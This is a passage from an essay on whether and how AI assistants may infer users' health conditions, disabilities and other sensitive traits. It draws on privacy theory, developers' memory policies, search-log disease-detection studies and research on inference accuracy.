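Nissenbaum doesn't think contextual integrity allows companies to infer whatever they like as long as they keep it to themselves. She compares inference to a food chain, in which analysts use simple data to produce more revealing data. The American retailer Target, for example, used customers' purchases to identify pregnant customers. Companies commonly assume that if they obtained the shopping data properly, the same loose rules cover whatever they derive from it.

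Nissenbaum thinks this confuses what is possible with what is defensible. If the accepted norm is that Facebook learns a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, then Facebook presumptively breaks that norm by inferring it from the user's network of friends, just as it would by buying it from a data broker. Nissenbaum's view is therefore close to Rumbold and Wilson's and conflicts with Mainz's Inference Principle. She even suggests that the stricter norms for sensitive facts might apply to the simpler data used to infer them, so a shop would have to treat purchases of vitamins and toiletries as carefully as news of a pregnancy. On that approach, the note about Ruth's cooler bag would count as health information.

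How much this restricts an assistant depends on who counts as a recipient. If a conclusion exists only while the model writes one reply, it is hard to argue that anyone has received it, but if it is saved in a profile that the company's other systems can search, the company has plainly received it. Contextual integrity therefore gives much stronger support for limiting storage than for banning inference.

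The five parameters also don't cover how information is used. When the assistant quietly leaves jobs with long shifts out of Ruth's search results, no information about her reaches a new recipient, so no flow has broken a norm. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a parameter for use, and she says she is "increasingly persuaded". She is worried about company takeovers, in which a buyer gets data that the rules might have stopped it from obtaining any other way. For assistants, Ruth's case is a better reason to add the parameter, because hiding the jobs harms her without any transfer of data.

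### Solove's argument against sensitive categories

Many privacy laws give extra protection to data in a list of sensitive categories, such as health, religion and ethnic origin. The European Union calls this special category data, and organisations may not process it unless an exception applies. In *Data Is What Data Does*, the law professor Daniel Solove (2024) calls the whole approach a dead end.

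Solove's main argument is that a company with enough data and a good algorithm can infer something sensitive from most data that isn't on the list. Many of the laws treat data as sensitive if it supports such an inference. Under those laws, nearly all personal data is sensitive, and most organisations are breaking the law on a vast scale. Legislators could avoid this by protecting only data that states a trait outright, but then an employer could use Ruth's mealtimes and her irritated skin in place of her diagnosis. He also thinks the categories are arbitrary and their borders too blurry to be useful.

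He would have the law protect data in proportion to the harm and risk that a particular collection, use or transfer creates. The note about the cooler bag would need little protection in a trip planner and a great deal in a recruitment tool. Such a rule could also cover an employer who marks Ruth down for needing breaks at set times without considering why she needs them. A list of forbidden health data might not cover that employer.

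Solove's argument is stronger against rules that list kinds of data than against rules that list kinds of conclusions. There is no good way to decide whether a cooler bag counts as health information, but "user has type 1 diabetes" clearly does. A developer could therefore write a workable rule against saving sentences like that one, though the rule wouldn't remove the evidence behind them.

Judging by harm is difficult because someone has to predict the harm. The maker of a recruitment tool knows what the tool is for, but an assistant's memory may be used for whatever the user asks for next year, and the company assessing the risk has an incentive to underestimate it. Lists are crude, but an auditor can check fairly quickly whether a memory file contains diagnoses. It seems sensible to use a list to decide what an assistant may save and a test of harm to decide what it may do, since a company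 saves information before it knows how it will use it.

### Leaving the choice to the user

Ruth might want her assistant to remember her diabetes, while someone else with the condition might hate the idea. Users who share health information can benefit a lot. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) includes one user's account of a nurse who suggested four vaccinations for a trip. ChatGPT suggested a fifth, based on lab results the user had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. Because sharing can help but preferences differ, developers have a reason to let users decide. The large developers do so in different ways and at different points.

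In January 2026 Google let users connect Gmail, Photos and other apps to its assistant, Gemini. Josh Woodward wrote in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (2026) that Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions about sensitive data like your health", but will discuss such data if the user asks. Read literally, this restrains Gemini from drawing inferences. It could also mean that Gemini may draw an inference but should not bring it up or act on it, which would restrain use and disclosure to the user.

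The rule does not limit storage. Google also trains on prompts and responses, along with the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that helped to answer the prompts, according to Venkatachary (2026) in *Building Personal Intelligence*. Woodward says Google takes steps to filter or obscure personal data before training.

Much depends on what counts as asking. If Ruth asks for a packing list, she hasn't asked about her health, so a strict reading would rule out reminding her about medical supplies. It would also stop Gemini from considering diabetes when she requests a three-day fasting plan, where failing to mention it is most dangerous. Gemini could avoid this problem by asking everyone who wants such a plan whether they take insulin.

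When OpenAI began testing ChatGPT's memory, it promised in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) to limit what ChatGPT stored, by steering it away from "proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details" unless the user explicitly asked. OpenAI now tells users on its main memory page that sensitive information "can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT", and advises them to review their settings or use a temporary chat. The older promise still appears in *Your Year with ChatGPT*, so OpenAI's published statements no longer match.

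The new wording restricts none of the four points by default. It gives the user some control over storage and relies on the user to watch for the rest. It also doesn't account for inferences. Ruth shared information about a cooler bag with ChatGPT, not about her diabetes, so she may not realise that there is anything to review.

OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated in November, sets more specific limits on how the company uses data imported from users' connected medical records and health apps. OpenAI says it doesn't use this data to target ads or train its foundation models. Conversations about the records get less protection. They can create ordinary memories if the user has memory turned on, and OpenAI may use them to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. The notice doesn't extend the promise about ads to what users type about their health or to what ChatGPT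 infers from it.

Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Claude leaves health, religion, race, ethnicity, politics and gender identity out of memory by default. If the user turns these topics on, Claude shows a notice each time it saves something about one of them. Anthropic says Claude removes the sensitive items it has saved if the user turns the setting off again.

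These rules restrict only what Claude stores. Claude can still infer an illness during a conversation and take it into account. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* notes that the search of past chats has a separate switch, so the setting doesn't cover everything Claude can look up later. A conversation about insulin might turn up in a search even if it left no trace in Ruth's memory file.

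Claude never saves criminal history, immigration status or government ID numbers, even if the user asks it to. Anthropic gives safety and privacy as the reason. This is a good reason, because a user who saves a note for convenience can't control who demands to see it later.

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the content and ads they see on its platforms. Nusca (2025) reports in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* that people can't opt out. When it announced the change, Meta (2025) said that it doesn't use conversations about health, religious views, sexual orientation, political views, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show ads. This promise applies only to ads. It doesn't mention recommended posts and groups, which the conversations also influence, and it doesn't stop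 Meta from inferring these traits or storing the inferences.

Solove's objection to categories applies here. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may see ads for hiking boots. If Ruth chats about keeping things cold on flights, the topic is travel, and the promise doesn't clearly stop Meta from showing her ads on that basis. An advertiser whose cooler bags sell mostly to people with diabetes could then reach many of them without anyone using a health topic to target them.

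### Separate storage for health conversations

Users can keep chats about their health separate from their other chats by putting them in a project, a workspace for related chats. In Claude, each project has its own memory, and chat searches within a project cover only that project. OpenAI offers a similar option called project-only memory, which prevents chats inside a project and chats outside it from drawing on each other.

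If Ruth kept all her questions about insulin in one project, an assistant drafting a job application outside it should not draw on them. This separation limits which tasks can use the information. It also limits disclosure, because the assistant can't put something in a covering letter if it has no access to it. It doesn't limit storage, since the company still holds the conversations.

Separate storage also depends on Ruth knowing which of her conversations are about health. She would mention the cooler bag in a chat about flights and the unsweetened drinks in a chat about groceries. Both details would be stored outside the project, along with most of the evidence for her condition. Separate storage is therefore good at containing what a user has said about an illness, but much worse at preventing an assistant from inferring it.

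### Inferences the user never sees

Users can't object to a conclusion they don't know about, which is a serious problem for any rule that relies on their choice. The developers offer partial remedies. Woodward says Gemini will try to explain which connected information it used, and users can ask if it doesn't. ChatGPT may list sources under a reply, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped the reply. Claude's notices appear when it saves a sensitive topic, so they wouldn't alert Ruth to a conclusion that affected one answer but wasn't saved.

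Hidden mistakes can last a long time. Venkatachary describes how Gemini might infer from a receipt for concert tickets that a user loves heavy metal, when the tickets were a present for the user's brother. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, the lawyers Loomba and Leong (2026) imagine someone who can't eat gluten asking for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. The system infers that the allergy has gone, saves this, and bases later recommendations on it without telling the user. Even if a user notices an error and corrects it, the error may persist, since Google acknowledges that Gemini sometimes misses corrections.

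This is a much weaker objection to Nissenbaum's and Solove's versions of the position, because a rule that bars a recruitment tool from acting on an inferred illness applies whether or not the applicant finds out. So users can sensibly choose what an assistant remembers for their own benefit, but their silence shouldn't count as permission for uses they can't see.

### Whether anyone can check how an inference is used

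A rule on use does little if nobody can tell when a company breaks it. Ruth sees the jobs her assistant suggests but not the ones it leaves out. Without a record of why the model left a job out, the company may not know whether it broke the rule either.

A tester with many accounts can detect this even though a single user can't. Yan and colleagues found shifts in film recommendations by comparing matched conversations, and a regulator could test job searches the same way, with pairs of invented users who differ only in the cues about health. Regulators can also ask companies about their practices. In November 2026, a working group at Japan's communications ministry published its review of how Google, Meta, TikTok and the Japanese company LY handle user data. According to 日本時事新聞's *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用 総務省WG、大手4社の利用者情報の点検結果まとめる* (2026), the group looked for the first time at how the companies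 use AI to deliver ads, and reported that Meta uses adults' conversations with Meta AI to do so.

Rules on use are hard to enforce, but a ban on inference would be harder, so concerns about enforcement favour rules on use. A use eventually changes an answer or an action, which a tester can measure, whereas an inference may leave no trace outside the model's activations.

### Breaches, court orders and new purposes

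Storing a conclusion creates risks regardless of how the assistant behaves. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is an independent 2% chance that a hacker, a court or a new owner gets hold of the conclusion in Ruth's memory file. Over ten years the chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A rule requiring deletion after a year would reduce this to 2%, and a rule against saving the conclusion at all would bring it close to zero.

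A court order is plausible. In its health notice, OpenAI reserves the right to disclose personal data to comply with a legal obligation or as part of a business transaction. Loomba and Leong point out that saved memories typically sit in searchable storage, much like an ordinary database. A search for "diabetes" would immediately find a saved diagnosis, while someone would have to interpret the four notes to infer the same thing. That difference is shrinking because anyone with the notes can now have a language model interpret them.

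For some users, the outsider is their employer. Anthropic says that on workplace plans an organisation's owners can't view an employee's individual memories, but administrators can export all of them. Claude saves sensitive topics on these plans only if both the employer and the employee have turned the feature on, and an employee who wants to hide a health condition would be wise to leave it off. Deleting a conversation doesn't delete the memories made from it, which Anthropic keeps until someone deletes them separately. OpenAI does the same with ChatGPT's saved memories.

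Defenders of the position can accept all this, because they want to restrict storage too. But accepting it rules out the weakest version of their view, which would let a company keep any inference as long as it behaves well.

Changes of purpose are harder to deal with. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI's advertising rules changed four times between March and August 2026. This shows how quickly the terms can change for someone who turned memory on in February. It doesn't show that OpenAI has misused anyone's conversations, because allowing health ads isn't the same as targeting people by their health. OpenAI's old promise about health details lasted longer, but it has now been removed from the main memory page too.

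The usual reply is that limits on use should attach to the information when the company collects it and bind anyone who holds it later, including a buyer. Nissenbaum's proposed parameter for use is meant to do this. A company can't guarantee this in a policy it is free to rewrite, so this part of the position needs legislation, or at least a contract that users can enforce.

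## The case for letting assistants infer

Limits on use and disclosure mainly address the dangers of inferring a trait, but some people put more weight on the benefits. They argue that an assistant that refuses to infer fails the people the refusal is meant to protect, because it can't warn someone who is falling ill and it makes a disabled user explain the same need repeatedly. They would leave it to the law to deal with employers who screen applicants for illness.

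### Illness in search logs

Doctors often find pancreatic cancer too late to treat it, because early symptoms such as indigestion and back pain usually have a harmless cause. About three quarters of patients die within a year of diagnosis. In *Screening for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma using Signals from Web Search Logs* (2016), Paparrizos, White and Horvitz tested whether a search engine could spot the disease sooner.

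The researchers had no medical records, so they treated what people typed as evidence of a diagnosis. In logs from Microsoft's Bing search engine, they found 1,072 people who had searched for at least one symptom and later typed something like "just diagnosed with pancreatic cancer". They compared these people with about three million others who had searched for symptoms but never for the disease, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their earlier searches. Some of the best predictors were sequences of searches. A search for back pain made a prediction of cancer less likely, but a search for back pain followed by one for yellow skin or eyes made it more likely.

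The classifier's sensitivity, the share of ill people it catches, depended on how many false alarms the researchers allowed. At one per 100,000 healthy people, it caught 52 of the 1,072 ill people, or about 5%, and wrongly flagged 30 healthy people. At one per 10,000, it caught 8%. In a smaller group with long search histories, the classifier still caught 6.5% of cases under the stricter limit five months before the person typed the diagnosis.

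In *Detecting neurodegenerative disorders from web search signals*, White, Doraiswamy and Horvitz (2018) looked for Parkinson's disease in 18 months of Bing logs from 31.3 million people, 703 of whom had typed that they had it. Besides searches for symptoms, their classifier used behaviour that few people would think of as health information, such as how often someone repeated a search and whether their mouse cursor shook. It identified 42% of the 703 at a false positive rate of 1%, and 35% at 0.1%. Early results for Alzheimer's disease were similar.

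Among 31 million people, a false positive rate of 0.1% means about 31,000 false alarms and roughly 240 correct ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be right. The true share of correct alerts is probably higher, because many people with Parkinson's never mention having it in their searches, and the researchers had to count them as healthy.

### Worked example: why most alerts are wrong

Suppose 1 in 1,000 users has an illness. An assistant has a sensitivity of 80% and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). These figures are invented. Among 100,000 users, the results are:

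| | Has the illness | Doesn't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| No alert | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,079 alerts, or about 7%, are right. Catching every ill person would raise this only to 9%. Raising specificity to 99.9% would help much more, because it would cut false alarms to about 100 and make 44% of alerts right.

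Under the rule used earlier for Ruth's packing reminder, alerts this unreliable do more good than harm only if a correct one helps at least 12.5 times as much as a false one hurts. A suggestion to mention some symptoms at the next doctor's appointment might meet that condition, but sending everyone for a scan probably wouldn't. Paparrizos and colleagues cite an estimate that active screening isn't cost-effective unless the chance of finding the disease or its precursors is reasonably high, for example 16%.

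The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer did a similar calculation for the Bing study in *Can search engine data predict pancreatic cancer?* (2017). He assumed that 10 in 100,000 users have undetected pancreatic cancer, that the classifier catches one of those 10, and that it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the other users. It would then raise about 11 alerts, 10 of them false. The researchers' count of 52 correct alerts to 30 false looks far better, partly because it uses the stricter setting and partly because the disease was more common in their sample, at about 1 in 2,800. With the stricter setting and Gigerenzer's lower disease rate, about a third of alerts would be correct.

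Gigerenzer also objects to the researchers' suggestion that screening could increase five-year survival. Someone who learns of a cancer a year earlier survives a year longer after diagnosis even if they die on the same day. To show that alerts save lives, researchers would need to show that fewer people die.

An assistant can ask the user questions, which isn't possible with a search log alone. If a few questions cleared 90% of the people it had wrongly flagged and none of those who were ill, 44% of the remaining alerts would be correct. The questions could still frighten people, especially if they were unexpected.

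An assistant can make inferences about a subject the user has already raised. Suppose someone asks about indigestion, having mentioned back pain in one earlier chat and itchy skin in another. An assistant that treats these separately could give three reassuring answers, while one that considers them together might suggest seeing a doctor. This seems to me a much better use of inference than silently screening everybody, because the person has asked for help with a symptom and a worrying answer is one they might expect.

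### Newer attempts at early detection

Researchers have since asked for consent and checked the diagnoses. In *Using online search activity for earlier detection of gynaecological malignancy*, Barcroft, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) studied the Google search histories of 235 women referred to a London hospital with suspected cancer, 61 of whom turned out to have a malignancy. Their best result came from the 153 women who had searched for health topics, using searches made at least 60 days before referral. Given one woman with cancer and one without, the model would rank them correctly about 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

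Barcroft and colleagues think earlier studies were probably too optimistic because they compared people with cancer to healthy people. When a worried user asks about symptoms, an assistant would have to tell cancer apart from a harmless condition with the same symptoms, which is harder.

Shopping records are another source of clues. In an earlier British study, women with ovarian cancer had bought more pain and indigestion medicines in the months before diagnosis, though the effect was small and the lower end of its confidence interval was close to zero. *Cancer loyalty card study-2 (CLOCS-2)* (Toopchiani, Codling and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study of ten cancers that plans to compare the loyalty-card records of 1,450 patients with those of 1,450 people without cancer. Recruitment runs until January 2028. If the study succeeds, shops might one day alert customers whose purchases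 cross a threshold.

Work on dementia is at an earlier stage. Shen, Benge and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Smartphone Sensing Reveals Gait and Typing Biomarkers of Cognitive Impairment*, collected sensor data from the phones of 21 older adults. *Conversational AI for Perceived Cognitive Decline Screening in Older Adults* (2026) uses a chatbot, which is closer to an assistant, but the chatbot conducts a purpose-built interview and screens for perceived decline, which is not a diagnosis. None of these projects tests a general-purpose assistant on ordinary conversations. Downing, Tramontozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis*, reviewed 40 studies and said the field was still new, with privacy and bias problems unsolved.

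### Help without having to explain

Many disabled people have to disclose their disability to each new employer, doctor or driver they need something from. An assistant that notices the need could spare its user one more explanation. A school of thought called ability-based design generalizes this idea. According to *Towards softerware* (2025), its supporters want systems to adapt automatically so that users don't have to adapt to them.

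For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled Americans about the assistants they use or used to use. Seven welcomed an assistant that carried information about their disability or body into later chats. One who had mentioned using a wheelchair was pleased to get accessible suggestions for outings without asking again. Another, who makes media about blindness, doesn't remember telling ChatGPT about being blind and thinks it "picked up on it from all my content". That person was happier telling an assistant than a taxi driver, because drivers had cancelled when they learned that their passenger was blind.

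Most of this enthusiasm was for an assistant that remembers what people tell it, so it is weaker support for one that infers what they haven't said. Participants often asked for text that suits a screen reader, or for a place without stairs, and named their diagnosis only for medical questions or when they expected the name to explain a lot. An assistant that infers the diagnosis takes away their choice about when to disclose it. One participant used ChatGPT without an account so that it couldn't build up a picture of them and judge it.

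Assistants also overused what they knew about users. After one participant mentioned that caregivers prepare things in the morning, the assistant began ending every answer with a reminder to have them loosen the cap on a water bottle. Another participant kept getting recommendations for the same wheelchair-taxi company. The users had volunteered these facts, and a wrong guess applied this persistently would be worse.

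Some accessibility researchers object to automatic adaptation itself. *Towards softerware* argues that monitoring people to adapt to them raises problems of agency, trust and privacy. *Option-Driven Design* (2023) points out that web standards deliberately hide which input devices people use, partly to protect users of assistive technology. It adds that people who use a technology together may prefer to settle conflicting needs among themselves. In *Reflections and Recommendations on AI Adoption Practice from a Mixed-Ability Research Group* (2026), every member of the group doubted that AI protects information about disability. Yet one was "very tempted" to connect Gemini to Google Workspace because it would help sift through so much information.

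An assistant can often infer what a user needs without inferring a disability. If a user keeps asking it to remove asterisks, it can offer to leave them out from now on. It doesn't have to infer that the user is blind, and the user can decline the offer. This won't help with needs the user hasn't expressed yet, but it gives users most of what the interviewees valued and matches how they already talk to assistants.

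### Advice that depends on a condition

Taheri and colleagues also heard about advice that ignored a disability. When a user with muscular dystrophy felt unwell, an assistant told them to get up and take a walk. Another user, who can't stand, was warned not to stand up too quickly. Both had already named their conditions, and the second expected the assistant to infer from the name that they couldn't stand.

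Training a model to follow a broad ban on inference might produce more of this useless advice, because concluding that someone with spinal muscular atrophy probably can't stand is itself an inference about disability. To avoid this, the ban would have to let the assistant reason from a condition the user has stated, but stop it from inferring a condition from clues. The assistant could then miss the danger in Ruth's fasting plan, which comes from a condition she hasn't mentioned.

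### Predicting age to protect minors

Age is a protected trait, and OpenAI deliberately infers it. In January 2026 it began using a model to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the model uses how long the account has existed, when the user is active, how usage changes over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user talks about. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave.

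When the system predicts that a user may be under 18, it restricts content such as graphic violence, sexual roleplay and material that promotes unhealthy dieting. It also defaults to this safer version when the prediction is uncertain. A user moved out of the adult version gets an email and can reverse the change by sending a selfie or a government ID to an outside company, Persona.

In March 2026, The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said that ChatGPT's age-detection system had classed about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite error, in which adults are put in the teenagers' version and are unhappy about what they have to hand over to get out. OpenAI can reduce either error by moving the threshold, but at any given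 accuracy this increases the other.

Age prediction is nonetheless a fairly good model for how to use an inferred trait. It has a stated purpose, and users can see the resulting category and correct it. Users can stop OpenAI from guessing their age by proving it, but that means giving up more information to avoid an inference. They can also email an objection.

The example doesn't extend easily to illness. Almost everybody has a document that proves their age, and an adult who briefly gets the teenagers' version loses little. Ruth has no document proving that she isn't ill, and asking her for medical records to correct a guess would be absurd.

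### Fairness that requires noticing difference

Under US law, a clothes shop that bans its staff from wearing anything on their heads can usually refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap, but may have to accommodate a hijab. A model that treats both the same gives bad legal advice. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and argues that fairness researchers have paid too much attention to treating groups identically. By its count, a model that ignored group differences could do perfectly well on 32 of 37 existing fairness benchmarks.

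They wrote eight sets of questions. In half of each set the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it doesn't. They score models in two ways:

- Difference awareness is the share of questions needing a distinction on which the model picks the right group.
- Contextual awareness divides the same correct answers by themselves plus the cases where the model draws a distinction that isn't warranted.

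Say a model correctly answers 700 of the 1,000 questions in the first half and draws 300 unwarranted distinctions in the second. Its difference awareness is 700/1,000 and its contextual awareness is 700/(700 + 300), so both are 0.7. A model that never draws distinctions scores zero on difference awareness.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B, scored at least 0.95 on popular fairness tests but rarely reached 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased usually made difference awareness worse, even on factual questions. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might then answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences led them to see differences where they shouldn't.

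Those models are old now, and multiple-choice questions are a poor guide to how an assistant treats a real user. The bigger limitation for this debate is that the questions name the groups, so they show why an assistant may need to consider a trait it knows about, but not why it should guess one. If Ruth asks whether her employer can refuse her a break, the assistant can explain that the rules may differ for people with a medical condition, without guessing whether she has one. That approach works less well when dozens of conditions might matter, because few people want to read dozens of caveats.

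Whether knowing a trait makes a model's decisions more or less biased is a separate question, on which experiments point both ways.

### Estimating traits to find discrimination

A company can't tell whether its recruitment tool rejects disabled applicants unless it knows, at least roughly, which applicants are disabled. Kornilov (2025), in *When Algorithms Learn to Discriminate*, complains that US guidance assumes companies can test for bias with data they are forbidden to collect (what the law permits varies by country and trait). Kornilov suggests training a second model to guess disability from the recruitment tool's scores. If it succeeds, the scores contain information about disability and someone should find out why. Kornilov also suggests grouping applicants by behaviour, such as irregular clicking, and checking whether some groups do worse.

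Neither method fully removes the need for trait data. Somebody has to label which people in the second model's training data are disabled. Grouping by behaviour avoids that, but an auditor who finds that irregular clickers do badly still doesn't know whether they are disabled.

Estimated traits also distort the result. Suppose a tool shortlists 50% of applicants without diabetes and 30% of those with it, and 64% of the applicants an auditor marks as diabetic have the condition. The marked group will have a shortlisting rate of 0.64 × 30% + 0.36 × 50%, or about 37%. If diabetes is rare enough for the unmarked group to stay near 50%, the auditor measures a gap of about 13 percentage points instead of the real 20. Such errors make discrimination look smaller, though an auditor who knows the error rate can correct for it. If the errors are related to who gets shortlisted, the estimate could be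 too high or too low.

I find the argument from audits convincing, but it supports letting auditors infer traits more than it supports letting assistants do so. An auditor can work on a separate copy of the data, publish rates for whole groups and delete the individual guesses, so Ruth's assistant never has to learn anything about her.

### The right not to know

Many medical ethicists defend a right not to know, which lets people decline information about their own health. Some people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited condition with no cure, choose never to take the genetic test. An unrequested alert takes that choice away. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025) warns that software can detect disability from data such as mouse movements, and could track its progress before the person knows their diagnosis.

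The right not to know seems to matter most when an alert gives someone little they can act on. Surgery can sometimes cure pancreatic cancer if doctors find it early enough, so most people would probably want the warning. Fewer might want their assistant to tell them they show signs of dementia, although some would, so they could plan while they still can.

Asking Ruth whether she wants to know about her suspected dementia would reveal the suspicion. The assistant should instead ask beforehand and in general terms, perhaps when she sets it up, and let her choose separately for different kinds of illness. *Population-scale hand tremor analysis via anonymized mouse cursor signals* likewise proposes opt-in screening for neurological disorders.

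If she declines, it makes more sense for the assistant not to run the screening at all than to draw the conclusion and say nothing. Otherwise it would be keeping a secret about its own user's health, and she might ask why its answers had changed. The right not to know is therefore a good reason to restrain the inference itself, at least for systematic screening of people who haven't opted in. It is a much weaker reason when Ruth asks for a fasting plan, because she needs to know about the danger to decide whether to go ahead.

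### Helping someone and deciding for them

Even a correct inference can lead an assistant to take over decisions its user would rather make. One of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed kept getting unrequested warnings about losing disability benefits, a risk they already understood. Another asked which jobs would suit their access needs and was advised to get better at handling criticism. Both responses were relevant to the person's disability but patronising, and a more accurate model of the user wouldn't necessarily fix that.

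Adding something to an answer is less paternalistic than taking something away, because Ruth can ignore a packing reminder but can't object to jobs she never sees. Age prediction does take things away, which is easier to defend for a 13-year-old than for an adult.

Suspected dementia is a harder case. If someone who seems increasingly confused asks an assistant to send their savings to a stranger, complying could ruin them, but refusing could humiliate a person who is competent. An assistant could require an extra check on any unusually large transfer, whoever asks for it. This would catch some cases without the assistant having to judge anyone's mental state, but it wouldn't catch a confused person who confidently confirms the payment.

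### What others could do with the inference

A classifier that warns patients could also help an insurer avoid them, even if most of its alerts are false. In the worked example, a person with an alert has about a 7% chance of having the illness, which is far too low for a diagnosis but 74 times the average risk. An insurer free to charge these customers more could profit from doing so. People can therefore have good reason to fear an inference that is too inaccurate to help them.

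Using data for a new purpose can surprise people, even when the purpose is well-meant. Microsoft collected Bing's logs to improve its search results, and researchers then used them to look for Parkinson's disease. The terms of service allowed this and the researchers worked with de-identified data, but someone who searched for "hands shaking" in 2016 probably didn't expect their search to be used this way.

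The possibility that their information will be reused affects what people are willing to share. One of Taheri and colleagues' participants had mentioned their disability in an assistant's instructions. When the company behind the assistant quickly rejected them for an internship, they wondered whether it had looked at their history. They had no evidence that it had, and no way to find out. The researchers also cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, in which 60% of respondents said they would prefer an AI reader to a human one for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents said they would prefer the AI if a technology company received the images.

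*Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* discusses using AI in the cloud for now and moving to models on people's own devices when that becomes possible. If Ruth's assistant ran entirely on her phone, it could remind her about her insulin without giving the developer a conclusion about her health to sell or hand over to a court.

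## How often assistants infer, and how often they are wrong

Everyone in this dispute assumes that an assistant can often work out what a user hasn't said. Good evidence shows that language models can do this for gender and country, but there is much less evidence for illness and disability. Mistakes also affect some people more than others.

### Guessing traits from ordinary text

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. To test this more widely, the researchers read 520 Reddit profiles, recorded eight attributes wherever they could work them out, and then gave the comments to nine models. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the researchers' label 85.5% of the time overall, and 98% of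 the time for sex, 92% for relationship status, 78% for age and 63% for income.

These figures overstate the model's accuracy. The researchers checked its answers against their own reading of the Reddit users' comments, without asking the users about themselves. They scored only the labels they were at least "quite certain" of, which excluded people whose comments gave nothing away. The result shows that GPT-4 could read the available clues nearly as well as a careful person, at about a hundredth of the cost, but not that it would be right about 85.5% of users.

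Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied a situation closer to an assistant's in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. They used Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to filter out messages in which people described themselves outright, and then to infer the traits from the rest. They scored the model with F1, which combines the share of its guesses that were right with the share of people in each group that it found. A perfect score is 1.

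| Trait | Always guessing the most common answer | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.51 |

When the model settled on the right gender or country, it typically did so within the first 5% of a person's history.

The model's accuracy varied widely between groups, which the averages don't show. It correctly identified 89% of the men but half of the women, and it labelled 165 of the 360 women as men. It didn't correctly identify the age group of any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It also placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, often the US or UK. In its written explanations, it treated technical topics as a sign of being male, technical skill as a sign of being Western, fluent English as a sign of being American, and up-to-date interests as a sign of being young. A model's explanation doesn't always reflect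 how it reached its answer, but the errors are consistent with these associations.

The researchers also tested how well the model could infer religion for 212 of the Indian participants, and it scored 0.71 using their ChatGPT histories. About 80% of Indians are Hindu, so if the participants were typical, always guessing "Hindu" would also score about 0.71. The model did better with the same people's YouTube searches (0.83), so an assistant that can see other accounts may learn more about religion from those than from chats.

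Neither study tested illness or disability. The closest evidence is that the classifiers used to detect cancer and Parkinson's disease from search logs missed most cases. A language model with months of Ruth's chats might do much better, but we can't tell much about that from accuracy on gender.

Newer models probably infer more than Llama 3.3 does. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models generally infer attributes more accurately than smaller ones in the same family, though size predicts accuracy poorly across families. Even a better model can infer only so much from weak evidence, such as Ruth's cooler bag on its own.

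### What ChatGPT saved about its users

Models can infer traits when researchers ask them to, but products may not do so in normal use. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries written by ChatGPT. They came from 80 people, mostly in Europe and the US, who requested their data from OpenAI and donated it.

For 96% of the memory entries, the researchers found no sign that the user had asked ChatGPT to remember anything. GPT-4o, which they used to code the entries, labeled 28% as containing personal data under EU law and 7% as containing special category data such as health or religion. About a third of participants had something about their health in memory. GPT-4o also labeled 52% of entries as containing psychological content, which the researchers defined broadly enough to include wants and goals. Its labels for the two legal categories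 matched the human annotators' only 74% of the time, so the 28% and 7% are rough.

When ChatGPT saves a memory the user didn't request, it may be recording something the user said rather than inferring it. Dash and colleagues report that 84% of memories were directly grounded in users' own context. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their measure is how far the words in a memory also appear in the user's history, including earlier memories, and a memory can reuse someone's words while getting their meaning wrong.

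The researchers also used GPT-4o to rate whether each memory followed from the conversation. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One memory rated as weakly supported was "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT saved after a user asked for bands like Nirvana. Some of the memories rated as unsupported may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to. By these ratings, about 23% of the memories went beyond what the user had said, and most of those were logical inferences.

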